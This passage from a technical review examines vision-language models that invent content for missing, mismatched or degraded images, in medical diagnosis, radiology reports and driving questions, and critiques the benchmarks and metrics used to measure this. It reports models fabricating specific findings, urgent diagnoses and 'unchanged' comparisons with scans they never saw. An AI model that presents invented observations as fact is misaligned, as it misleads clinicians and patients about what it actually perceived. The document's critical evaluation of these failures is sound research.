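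The invented details can be very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 described kidney tissue when asked about a nonexistent slide, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked about the same one. Details like these would be false findings if they appeared in a radiology report.

The models detected the missing image more often in their chat interfaces than through their programming interfaces. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. The line is false, which partly excuses the errors it caused, but software could easily add such a line to a message whose image had failed to upload.

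Asadi and colleagues used similar wording to ask Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common individual answers, but the model diagnosed diseases more often than it gave those two answers. The diagnoses included heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma, all of which need urgent attention.

One explanation, from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, is that people publish images that show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a medical question is one that shows disease. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, since a user who asks for the "final diagnosis" on "my" scan seems to expect one. The experiment covers one model, and in a separate example GPT-5 reported a normal chest X-ray.

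A wrong image can have much the same effect as a missing one. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, ten open models received a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, or an unrelated image, and their mirage rates ranged from 45% to 88%. The judge was told what each image showed, so it didn't count accurate descriptions of the wrong image as mirages.

### How much accuracy survives

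For benchmarks with known answers, Asadi and colleagues define a second measure:

- mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

Across six benchmarks, four frontier models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. Most prompts told the models they must select an answer, so these scores measure how guessable the questions are, not how readily a model would invent an image if it were free to decline.

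The mirage score also does not correct for lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 71%. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about radiology images.

The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the models on tests of microscopy (MicroVQA), medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) and college subjects (MMMU-Pro). The no-image accuracies and mirage scores are calculated from the paper's counts. The last column gives accuracy with images on the questions that remain after filtering with B-Clean, described below.

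| Test and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 52.3 |
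| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 72.8 |

Asadi and colleagues write that for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy gained by adding them. But in their own results, Gemini-3-Pro gained more from images than it scored without them on both MicroVQA (36.7 points versus 32.1%) and MedXpertQA-MM (39.9 points versus 37.9%). On every benchmark, it was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them, so it also depended on images the most.

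### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To test how well a model could answer from text alone, researchers trained a "super-guesser" on ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with no image encoder, on 100,000 questions and answers without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing X-rays it had not been given.

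Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, responded that with a result like this "you know something is deeply wrong". The problem is the benchmark. The super-guesser had been trained on 100,000 examples of how ReXVQA's questions are written and which answers tend to be right, and the radiologists presumably hadn't. Its score means that a VLM could get a top score on ReXVQA without reading X-rays well, especially after training on the public questions. The score is not evidence that the super-guesser can diagnose anyone, or that VLMs with an encoder ignore X-rays.

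Asadi told Tangermann in *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre* that people underestimate how much information a question can give a model trained on the whole internet.

### Being told to guess

Benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on all three tests in the table above than when they removed the images without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better in 23 subjects when it answered as if an image were present and better in five when it guessed, with two tied, a split too uneven to be luck.

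The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if an image were present. This is plausible, but the guessing prompt also asked the model to justify its answer, and that request might have changed some answers. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. Whatever the cause, filtering a benchmark by asking a model to guess will miss some guessable questions.

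Hirano, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo*, compared the two models on 139 questions from Japan's diagnostic radiology board examination. The model with images got 45% right and the text-only model 41%, not a significant difference. But the prompt told the text-only model that it would get no images, which may have lowered its score. With so few questions, the result also doesn't rule out a benefit from images of up to about 11 percentage points. Two radiologists rated the vision model's explanations lower than the text-only model's, mainly because it misread images, for example by putting a lesion on the wrong side.

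### Removing the guessable questions

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for comparing models more fairly on an existing benchmark. The tester runs every candidate model without images and removes each question that any model answered correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. The removal step left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

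If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a five-option test, such as MicroVQA or MedXpertQA-MM, even if the text contained no clues. So the large number of removals doesn't mean that three quarters of the questions give away their answers.

The filter also leaves an unusually hard set, because it removes the questions that the prior gets right. On MicroVQA, the models scored between 15% and 23% on the remaining questions, about the same as guessing, so the images hardly helped. On MMMU-Pro, they answered 67% to 73% of the remaining questions correctly, although all three had got every one of them wrong without the image. Some of those answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, but surely not two thirds of them, so this is good evidence that the models were using the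 images.

Asadi and colleagues report that cleaning changed the ranking of models on two of the three tests. Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three, but the other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro, by about five questions, and on MedXpertQA-MM, by about ten. Asadi and colleagues warn that the scores are valid only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

### What a high no-image score proves

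If 90 of 100 chest X-rays are normal, a model that answers "normal" every time scores 90% without seeing any of them. A high no-image score shows that the questions are guessable, not that the model ignores images when it has them. On such questions, a good score with images is weak evidence of skill.

Matching answers with and without the image don't show whether the model used the image, because the radiologist would also call most of the X-rays normal after examining them. *Mirage Probes (2026)* similarly argues that when an image is present, nobody can tell from the output alone whether an answer came from it. The informative cases are the ten abnormal X-rays, where the usual answer of "normal" is wrong.

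How much images help varies widely between domains. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the gain from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten domains. Asadi and colleagues say they "do not claim that models never use images".

### When the image contradicts the text

To show that a model ignores an image it has received, researchers need an image that disagrees with the text. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays were normal, using 1,000 cases and text from patients' records. In some runs, they replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50%.

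| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray and matching text | 83 | 83 |
| Text only | 83 | 83 |
| X-ray only | 67 | 68 |
| Original text, swapped X-ray | 82 | 82 |
| Original X-ray, swapped text | 18 | 17 |

Both models did better than chance when given an X-ray without text, so they could get some information from the image. But when text was available, they hardly used the image. Each model's scores with text only and with swapped text add up to about 100%, as they would if it took every answer from the text.

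Following the text over the image isn't obviously a mistake. Text that is right 83% of the time gives odds of about 5 to 1, and an image reading that is right 67% of the time gives 2 to 1, so by Bayes' rule a model should usually follow the text when the two disagree. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text both as a report of findings and as clinical history, and if it included the findings, following it would be even more reasonable. But some X-rays are clearer than others, and a model that relied on its own reading of the clearest ones should have scored above 83% with both sources. Neither model did.

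Models can also rely on their priors instead of the image even when the image is clear and the question contains no misleading text. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. Average accuracy was 71% on typical images and 28% on rare ones, and the errors mostly matched normal anatomy. For patients whose kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" 96% of the time. Three medical students averaged 83% on the rare images.

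About one baby in 800 to 2,700 is born with extra fingers or toes. If a model counts six fingers on one normal hand in 50, a count of six is far more likely to be a mistake than a real sixth finger, so "five" is the better answer. A strong prior is therefore most harmful in a model that perceives images poorly. Telling models that the image might show a rare variant raised accuracy on those images by 4 to 14 points in all but one of the models shown, which fits this account. When frontier models could answer "Unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the rare images.

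### Yes and no on the road

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, ran similar tests on six open models. They asked yes/no driving questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights, and computed the correct answers from existing annotations of the images. The table shows results for questions about weather, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | When the answer is yes | When the answer is no | Answers changed by weather |
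|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | 13.4 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 39.3 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | 28.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 32.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 34.2 |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same accuracy, but SmolVLM gets it by mostly answering "no". It would miss more than half of the cases in which the driver should act or watch for something. Moondream tends to answer "yes", and on questions about junctions its accuracy was 85.0% when the correct answer was "yes" and 45.5% when it was "no". InternVL3 did best on junctions, at 80.2% overall, with almost no bias.

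These scores imply that "yes" is correct for about 46% of the weather questions, so always answering "no" would score 54%. The best model beat that by 24 points, but some of the margin could come from the wording of individual questions.

The no-image condition, in which models receive a blank picture, should show how much the image improves accuracy. Gangisetty and colleagues describe accuracy without the image as strong, and found that models often gave confident driving advice instead of replying that they couldn't see. But their main results tables cover only runs with images, so the gain from the image is unclear. They also excluded replies that were neither "yes" nor "no" from the accuracy figures, so a model that declined to answer for nine out of ten blank pictures and guessed correctly on the tenth would score 100%.

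For the last column, the team made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear daytime scenes and counted how often a model's answer changed. They interpret low figures as a failure to respond to the weather. But the correct answers to some questions, such as whether there is a traffic light, don't depend on the weather, so even a perfect model would score well below 100%. The measure also counts every change, correct or not. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, yet its accuracy was 12 points below LLaVA-OneVision's.

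Moondream's low figure is easier to interpret. Its accuracy was 80.2% on night scenes but only 36.6% on clear days, so it seems to recommend precautions whatever the picture shows. It also answered only 36.6% of negated questions correctly, compared with 73.4% for Qwen2.5-VL. A model that answers "yes" to both "Should the headlights be on?" and "Should the headlights be off?" must be wrong once, so a tester can detect the problem without removing the image.

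## Invented findings in radiology reports

A report generator usually receives a scan without a specific question and writes several sentences about it, so it must both identify what the scan shows and select what to mention. This allows more kinds of mistakes than answering a yes/no question does, and common text metrics miss some of the worst ones.

### One word at a time

*Automated Radiology Report Generation Based on Topic-Keyword Semantic Guidance* (2025) writes the probability of a whole report as a product:

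- p(report | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | word 1, image) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2, image) × …

Each word in a generated report depends on the image and on the words before it. After "there is no pleural", the next word is nearly always "effusion" (fluid around the lungs), whatever the image shows. The image mainly affects a few word choices, such as whether "there is" is followed by "no" or "a small".

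In *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression*, Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues (2026) built a report generator for chest CT and had it predict each word of 200 real reports from the correct preceding words. Setting all its visual tokens to zero raised the prediction error by only 0.9%, which suggests that the generator needed the scan to predict only a few of the words.

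When the image provides little information at a point where the report could continue in different ways, the model falls back on its language prior and writes what usually appears there in its training reports. About 90% of the text in the CT reports described normal anatomy. In early training runs, the generator soon produced fluent descriptions of a normal chest regardless of what the scan showed.

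*Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray. The radiologist reported a calcified aorta, a blunted corner at the base of the right lung and a compressed vertebra. The baseline model mentioned none of these and wrote that the lungs were clear, there was no effusion and the outline of the heart was unremarkable.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose a chest X-ray cuts off the lower corners of the lungs, where fluid collects. A generator could make four different errors:

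- An invented abnormality: it reports a mass in the visible part of the lung, where there is none.
- A missed abnormality: it leaves out a rib fracture that is plainly visible.
- An unsupported statement of normality: it writes "no effusion", although the picture doesn't show the area where an effusion would be.
- An invented comparison: it writes "heart size unchanged", although it received no earlier scan.

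The third error is hard to count because the statement may be true. If the patient has no fluid, "no effusion" counts as correct when compared with the radiologist's report. A model also cannot work out from the image which absences to mention. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that this depends on why the patient came for the X-ray.

Invented comparisons are easier to count, since the tester knows that the model had no earlier scan. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of generated reports referred to an earlier scan. The model had learned to do this from its training reports, because radiologists often compare scans. Removing such sentences from the training text reduced these errors by 99.8%, but the model's score for identifying findings fell by 4.0%. *Automated Structured Radiology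 Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) includes a report in which a newer model, a trained MedGemma-4B, called an effusion "unchanged" without having seen an earlier scan. A doctor could take that to mean the patient is stable.

### What the scores count

BLEU and ROUGE-L, the word-overlap scores from DriveBench, are also the most common scores for radiology reports. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (2024) counted 90 works that used BLEU and five that used RadGraph-based scores, which compare clinical content.

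Suppose a reference report reads: "The heart size is normal. The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion." One model copies it but drops the word "no". Another writes "Normal heart size. Clear lungs. No effusion." The table compares their scores, which are calculated without regard to punctuation or capitalization.

| Generated report | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Effusion | Sentences supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
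| Copy without "no" | 0.81 | 0.96 | Wrong | 2 of 3 |
| Correct, in other words | 0 | 0.48 | Right | 3 of 3 |

The copy has 13 of the reference's 14 words in the right order, so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 13 ÷ (13 + 14), or 0.96. Omitting one word from a 60-word report would give a ROUGE-L of 0.99. The correct report scores half as much as the copy because it is short and phrased differently.

The last two columns show roughly what clinical scores measure. CheXbert is a program that reads a report and labels 14 items, mostly conditions such as effusion or pneumonia. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) notes that it handles negation, so it can tell "no effusion" from "effusion". Testers compare its labels for the generated and reference reports:

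- F1 = 2 × correct findings ÷ (2 × correct findings + invented findings + missed findings)

If a model correctly reports 24 of 30 effusions and invents 10, its F1 for effusion is 48 ÷ 64, or 0.75. CheXbert F1 ignores location and size, so a small effusion on the left matches a large one on the right. Papers also use the term "CheXbert F1" for different averages. *CCD* (2025), for example, averages over only the five most common conditions.

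RadGraph F1 compares the generated and reference reports in more detail. RadGraph extracts the findings and body parts from each report, marks findings as present, absent or uncertain, and links them to locations. The F1 score measures how much of this information the two reports share, so it can penalize an effusion reported on the wrong side.

*MAIRA-2* (2024) introduced RadFact, which uses a language model to measure the share of generated sentences that the reference supports (correctness) and the share of reference sentences that the generated report supports (completeness). Invented findings lower correctness, and missed findings lower completeness. GREEN, another measure based on a language model, counts errors by type. According to *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), these include false findings, wrong anatomy, wrong severity and wrong comparisons.

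All these scores treat the radiologist's text as the truth, so they still depend partly on how it is written. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) rewrote reference reports in other styles without changing the findings, and this changed the ranking of nine models on many metrics. *RadRef* (2026) compared an "empty report" with the reports of MAIRA-2, a specialized generator. The empty report scored higher on 1.0% to 90.7% of studies, depending on the metric.

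### Captions that hardly changed

In the MedFM-Robust benchmark, Cui and colleagues also had their five VLMs caption up to 500 damaged images from ROCOv2, a collection of radiology images with captions from medical articles. Even at high severity, caption scores fell by less than 0.02 BLEU (another passage gives 0.025), or under 7% of the clean score. By contrast, a version of MedGemma they had fine-tuned to draw boxes lost 43 points on that task. Cui and colleagues conclude that captioning is highly robust, and suggest that it relies on general image features that survive the damage.

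This may be partly right, because a blurred chest X-ray is still recognizable as one. But a drop of only 0.02 BLEU could also come with serious errors. Dropping "no" in the example above lowered BLEU-4 from 1 to 0.81. If damage caused that error in one report out of ten and left the others perfect, the average would fall by just under 0.02.

We also don't know how much of the BLEU score depended on the images. The smallest drop, MedGemma's, was 0.013, so if every drop was under 7%, clean scores must have been at least 0.19. If a model scores 0.19 with the right image and 0.16 with another patient's, a drop of 0.02 removes two thirds of what the image contributed. If it scores only 0.02 with the wrong image, the same drop removes 12%. Cui and colleagues give no score for wrong or blank images, so we can't tell from their result whether a captioner is robust or mostly writes standard phrases.

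In *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026), the model's RadGraph score was 0.384 with the right scans and 0.345 with another patient's, so the right scans contributed only 10% of the total. Real reports from two different patients scored 0.247 when compared with each other. An image could therefore lose nearly all its useful detail without lowering such a score by much.

### Reports from damaged chest images

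Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images*, tested report generators on chest X-rays that were poor when taken because of motion, bad exposure or positioning. They compared 1,780 standard X-rays with 515 mildly poor and 514 severely poor ones. The table gives CheXbert precision and recall for the standard and severe groups. Lower precision means more invented findings, and lower recall means more missed ones.

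| Model | Precision, standard → severe | Recall, standard → severe |
|---|---|---|
| R2GenGPT | 0.337 → 0.320 | 0.254 → 0.274 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.215 → 0.210 | 0.203 → 0.209 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.215 → 0.225 | 0.228 → 0.273 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.226 → 0.218 | 0.163 → 0.203 |

These figures show almost none of the severe performance degradation that Zhu and colleagues describe. Precision barely changed, and every model missed slightly fewer findings on the severe images. The clearest decline was in wording. BLEU-4 for R2GenGPT, a specialized generator, fell from 0.123 to 0.095, while its CheXbert F1 was 0.275 in both groups.

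The groups contain different patients, though, so the stable scores don't show that poor images are harmless. Very ill patients often need an X-ray in bed, which tends to give a worse picture, and their reports tend to list more findings. In the full collection, lung opacity appeared in 33.7% of the mildly poor X-rays and 38.8% of the severely poor ones. A model that reported opacity at random would be right more often in the second group. Longer or less standard reference reports could also lower BLEU even if the model read the images equally well.

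Another weakness is how the images were sorted. The standard group consists of X-rays from stationary machines, while a Qwen model graded the poor ones. Zhu and colleagues checked this grader on 100 pairs of X-rays, each a bad picture and the repeat a technician took within 30 minutes. The grader passed on 99 pairs, but a tie counted as a pass, so giving every image the same grade would have scored 100. The pairs would be ideal for testing report generators, since each shows the same patient in a bad and a good picture. Apart from one printed example, the team used them only to check the grader.

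Another experiment by Bumgardner and colleagues comes closest to a blank-image test. For 304 chest CT scans, they replaced the visual tokens with zeros, random values or another patient's tokens. They did this after the model had trained on text that listed only abnormal findings, and again after it had trained on full reports. The table gives the average precision over 18 conditions.

| Visual tokens | Abnormal findings only | Full reports |
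|---|---|---|
| Right scan | 0.408 | 0.298 |
| Zeros | 0.114 | 0.146 |
| Random | 0.156 | 0.129 |
| Another patient's | 0.204 | 0.137 |

Without the scan, the model reported many more findings that weren't there. This is the opposite of the drift towards normality in the early training runs, and the training text probably explains much of the difference. A model trained on lists of diseases defaults to reporting diseases, much as the imagined scans in the Mirage study skewed towards disease. But precision also halved after training on full reports, so the lists can't be the whole explanation.

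The paper gives no recall for these conditions, so the change in missed findings is unknown. The model's F1 with the correct scans was only 0.222 on this sample, about half its score on the full set of 2,984. The experiment alters the tokens after the encoder, so it doesn't show what the model would write about a black scan.

Apparently nobody has counted invented and missed findings in reports on the same chest images with and without added blur, noise, cropping or a lower dose. *Revolutionizing Radiology Workflow with Factual and Efficient CXR Report Generation* (2025) comes close by testing slight rotation, scaling and low noise, but it measures stability with ROUGE-L, which would hardly change if a report switched from "no effusion" to "effusion". *Prior Knowledge Enhances Radiology Report Generation* (2022) added noise to the training images, and the accuracy of its reports fell from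 0.308 to 0.282. The effect of training on noisy images may differ from the effect of noise in the images a trained model is given. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* covers AI and low-dose chest X-rays, but apparently not written reports.

### Invented findings on clean images

Most counts of invented findings come from ordinary images, and even these counts are high. *MedHEval* (2025) counts invented findings with CheXbert on 490 chest X-rays. The largest recent count is in *HalluCXR* (2026), for which Wang and Li gave six models 856 chest X-rays and asked each model for a description, a yes/no answer and a list of possible diagnoses.

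On the 153 X-rays without abnormal findings, GPT-5.1 invented a finding in 54.0% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 89.1%, averaged over the three kinds of prompt. Models tended to invent common findings, such as lung opacity and effusion, and miss rare ones. Across all models, 71.2% of pneumothoraces (air around a collapsed lung) went unreported. We would expect this pattern if the models relied on their language prior when evidence from the image was weak.

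These rates probably overestimate how often models invent findings in reports. One prompt asked for possible diagnoses, which may include diseases the patient doesn't have, and 96.5% to 98.8% of the generative models' answers to it contained an error. Wang and Li also took the correct findings from radiologists' reports, so a visible finding that the radiologist didn't mention counted as invented. Word matching can also add false errors. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, an earlier labelling program used "edema" for the reference reports but didn't recognize "pulmonary edema" as a match, so it counted every mention of "pulmonary edema" as an invention.

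Ratings of harm are even less reliable. Wang and Li report that 36.4% to 80.2% of each model's outputs contained a clinically dangerous error, but a Gemini model judged the outputs of five of the six models, including Gemini 3 Flash. Two project members with clinical informatics training checked a sample and found no errors in 38 outputs, but the judge had flagged 34 of them. The judge's severity ratings were within one level of theirs 97.1% of the time, but on a three-level scale, random ratings would be that close 78% of the time.

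*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) compared five generators with radiologists' original reports from an emergency department, again without adding corruption to the images. It used RADPEER, a scale on which radiologists grade disagreements with a colleague's reading. One generator, Lingshu, reported a breathing tube that wasn't there. In another case, it missed a large pneumothorax on the right that the other models described correctly.

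## Recognizing an image that cannot be read

A model that declines to read a ruined image can't invent a finding in it. To do this reliably, it must identify the type of damage, judge whether the damage prevents this particular reading, and decline to answer even when nobody has asked about image quality. Tests often conflate these three abilities.

Suppose a patient moves during a chest X-ray, slightly blurring the image. A model may correctly identify the motion blur, but whether the blur matters depends on the question. The image may still show where a breathing tube ends but not whether a rib has a hairline crack. If asked whether the image is clear enough to show a crack, a model may correctly answer that it is not, yet the same model may answer "no fracture" when the doctor asks only about fractures.

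### Rejecting too few images and too many

Four measures describe how well a model rejects images:

- detection rate = unreadable images rejected ÷ all unreadable images
- false rejection rate = readable images rejected ÷ all readable images
- coverage = images answered ÷ all images
- error among answered cases = wrong answers ÷ images answered

Suppose a clinic asks a model a yes/no question about 100 chest X-rays, of which 80 are readable and 20 are not. Among the images it accepts, the model answers correctly for 90% of the readable ones and, by luck, for half of the unreadable ones. The table shows four ways the model could behave, assuming that the readable images it rejects are no harder than those it accepts.

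| Images rejected | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 18 | 18.0% |
| 2 unreadable | 10% | 0% | 98% | 17 | 17.3% |
| 16 unreadable, 10 readable | 80% | 12.5% | 74% | 9 | 12.2% |
| 20 unreadable, 50 readable | 100% | 62.5% | 30% | 3 | 10.0% |

Moving from the first row to the third halves the number of wrong answers, but ten patients with good X-rays then need a repeat or a human reader. Moving from the third row to the last avoids six more wrong answers but loses 36 correct answers about readable images. Ordinary accuracy counts a rejection as a wrong answer, so it would rank the rows in the opposite order, from 82% for the model that rejects nothing to 27% for the one that rejects the most.

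The detection rate alone is easy to inflate, because a model that rejects everything scores 100%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, which describes training models to decline blank and wrong images, calls the harm this training does to performance on valid images an open problem. DriveAnswer penalizes needless rejections by pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable one, but most of the tests below don't penalize them.

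### Scans with strong artifacts

Cheng and colleagues also made strong versions of the five weak artifacts described earlier, meant to leave a scan impossible to classify as normal or diseased. They asked the models the usual diagnostic question and read each reply by hand to see whether it flagged poor image quality. They didn't count refusals on ethical grounds or advice to see a specialist. On average, the models flagged 19.4% of the brain MRI scans, 12.8% of the retinal OCT scans and 11.5% of the chest X-rays.

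These averages cover very different results:

| Images | Model | Flagged as poor quality |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 94.5% |
| Brain MRI, motion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 82.5% |
| Brain MRI, motion | GPT-4o | 23.0% |
| Retinal OCT, bias field | MedGemma | 69.0% |
| Retinal OCT, bias field | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 47.1% |

The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged none of the strongly rotated MRI scans as unreadable, and it's not clear that it should have. Rotation turns the brain on its side but leaves the tumour in the picture, and a radiologist would turn the scan back. Strong cropping, by contrast, can remove the tumour altogether. If some of the images counted as unreadable were readable, the averages understate how well the models recognized the unreadable ones.

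The team also tested real damage, using 100 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had labelled ungradable. MedGemma flagged 78% of them, the highest rate of any model. This would be impressive if it rarely flagged readable photographs, but the article doesn't report how often it did, and the model's low accuracy on poor but readable photographs is a reason to suspect that it did so often. Cheng and colleagues published their labels for every reply, so anyone could calculate how often it flagged good photographs.

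### How the answer format changes the result

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. In one test on MRI scans, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of strongly damaged images when it could answer freely, but only 5.1% when the prompt restricted it to a category such as "normal" or "diseased". (The paper gives the 62.9%, with an identical confidence interval, for noise in one passage and for motion in another, so the two rates may not concern the same artifact.)

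Under the restricted format, a model can flag a bad image only by not following the prompt. The 5.1% is therefore weak evidence of whether Claude detected the damage. If the low averages include runs in this format, they partly measure how closely models follow the prompt. In practice, a program that accepts only "normal" or "diseased" also leaves no place for a warning.

*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) found a similar effect with skin lesions. The researchers covered the main lesion in 200 images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. When it had to answer directly, it abstained in only 12% of cases and usually diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When it had to describe the image first, it abstained in 72%, presumably because its description contained no lesion to diagnose. To know whether describing first is worth adopting, we would also need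 the abstention rate on the same images with the lesion uncovered.

### Telling a driving model that the picture is damaged

DriveBench includes two experiments on what Xie and colleagues call corruption awareness. In the first, they named the corruption in the question, such as asking about important objects "in the snowy day". They then measured how accuracy changed on the multiple-choice perception questions. The table gives the change in percentage points for eight of the nine models they report. The averages are calculated from their 15 separate results.

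| Model | Average of 15 corruptions | Brightness | Camera Crash | Frame Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | −19.6 | −5.8 | −6.1 | −18.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −10.3 | −9.7 | −20.9 | −29.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | −9.3 | −9.8 | −16.4 | −9.3 |
| GPT-4o | −8.0 | −8.7 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| InternVL2 | −7.1 | −7.2 | −17.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | −6.1 | −6.7 | +7.2 | +11.0 |
| Phi-3 | −4.5 | −4.2 | +3.0 | +8.3 |
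| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.6 | +0.3 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

Accuracy mostly fell, and Xie and colleagues found more replies like "it is not possible to determine the moving status". They conclude that the models are aware of the damage but acknowledge it only when prompted.

A simpler explanation may be that a prompt mentioning snow makes a model hedge whether or not it can see any. Brightening a frame presumably hides much less than turning it black, yet Phi-3.5 lost about as many points when the prompt mentioned brightness as when it mentioned lost frames. Qwen2-VL-72B's results are even harder to reconcile with awareness of the corruption, because its accuracy rose only under Camera Crash and Frame Lost, the two corruptions that remove images. Qwen2-VL-7B's results fit awareness better, since it lost the most points under those two.

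Small score changes in this experiment are not meaningful. Both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" to every question in the main test. In this experiment, the two models' scores changed by exactly the same amount under nine of the 15 corruptions, by up to 2.6 points. If both were still giving that constant answer, their scores could change only because "going ahead" was correct more or less often. The prompts that named the corruption therefore seem to have been used with a slightly different set of questions.

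Telling a model that a clean image is corrupted would help show whether it recognizes corruption or just follows the prompt. GPT-4o scored 61.0% on foggy frames, and nine points lower when the prompt mentioned the fog. It scored 59.0% on clear frames. If telling it that a clear frame is foggy also lowers its score by about nine points, the model is following the prompt. If its score stays near 59%, it must have checked the claim against the image. Xie and colleagues report no such control, and apparently nobody else has published one for driving VLMs.

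In the second experiment, the models were asked directly which corruption was present. Oryx and Qwen2-VL-72B did best, averaging about 52% across the five groups of corruption, while GPT-4o scored 40% and DriveLM-Agent 18%. LLaVA-1.5-7B identified 70% of the weather corruptions and 71% of the motion blurs, but only 10% of the transmission errors. It could evidently name some kinds of corruption but still kept answering "going ahead."

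The question "what is the current corruption" also presupposes that the image is corrupted. A model can answer it well and still be unable to tell a damaged frame from a clean one, which a car would need to do.

Tests on other kinds of images give conflicting results about which damage models notice. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) reports that GPT-4V detected Gaussian noise in general images but no other corruption. In *Losing the Plot* (2025), which used charts, some proprietary models occasionally mentioned poor image quality, but mostly for blur and rarely for noise. How a model handles one kind of damage therefore does not reliably predict how it will handle another.

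### Grading the quality of medical images

*Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedQ-Bench, which tests models on image quality instead of disease. It covers MRI, CT, endoscopy, pathology slides and retinal photographs, and includes real artifacts, simulated artifacts and AI-generated images. Its 2,600 perception questions are about whether an image has a given fault, what kind of fault it has, or how bad the fault is. The table shows accuracy in percent.

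| Reader | Yes/no | Kind of fault | Severity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 88.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5 | 82.3 | 60.5 | 58.3 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 66.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 63.1 |
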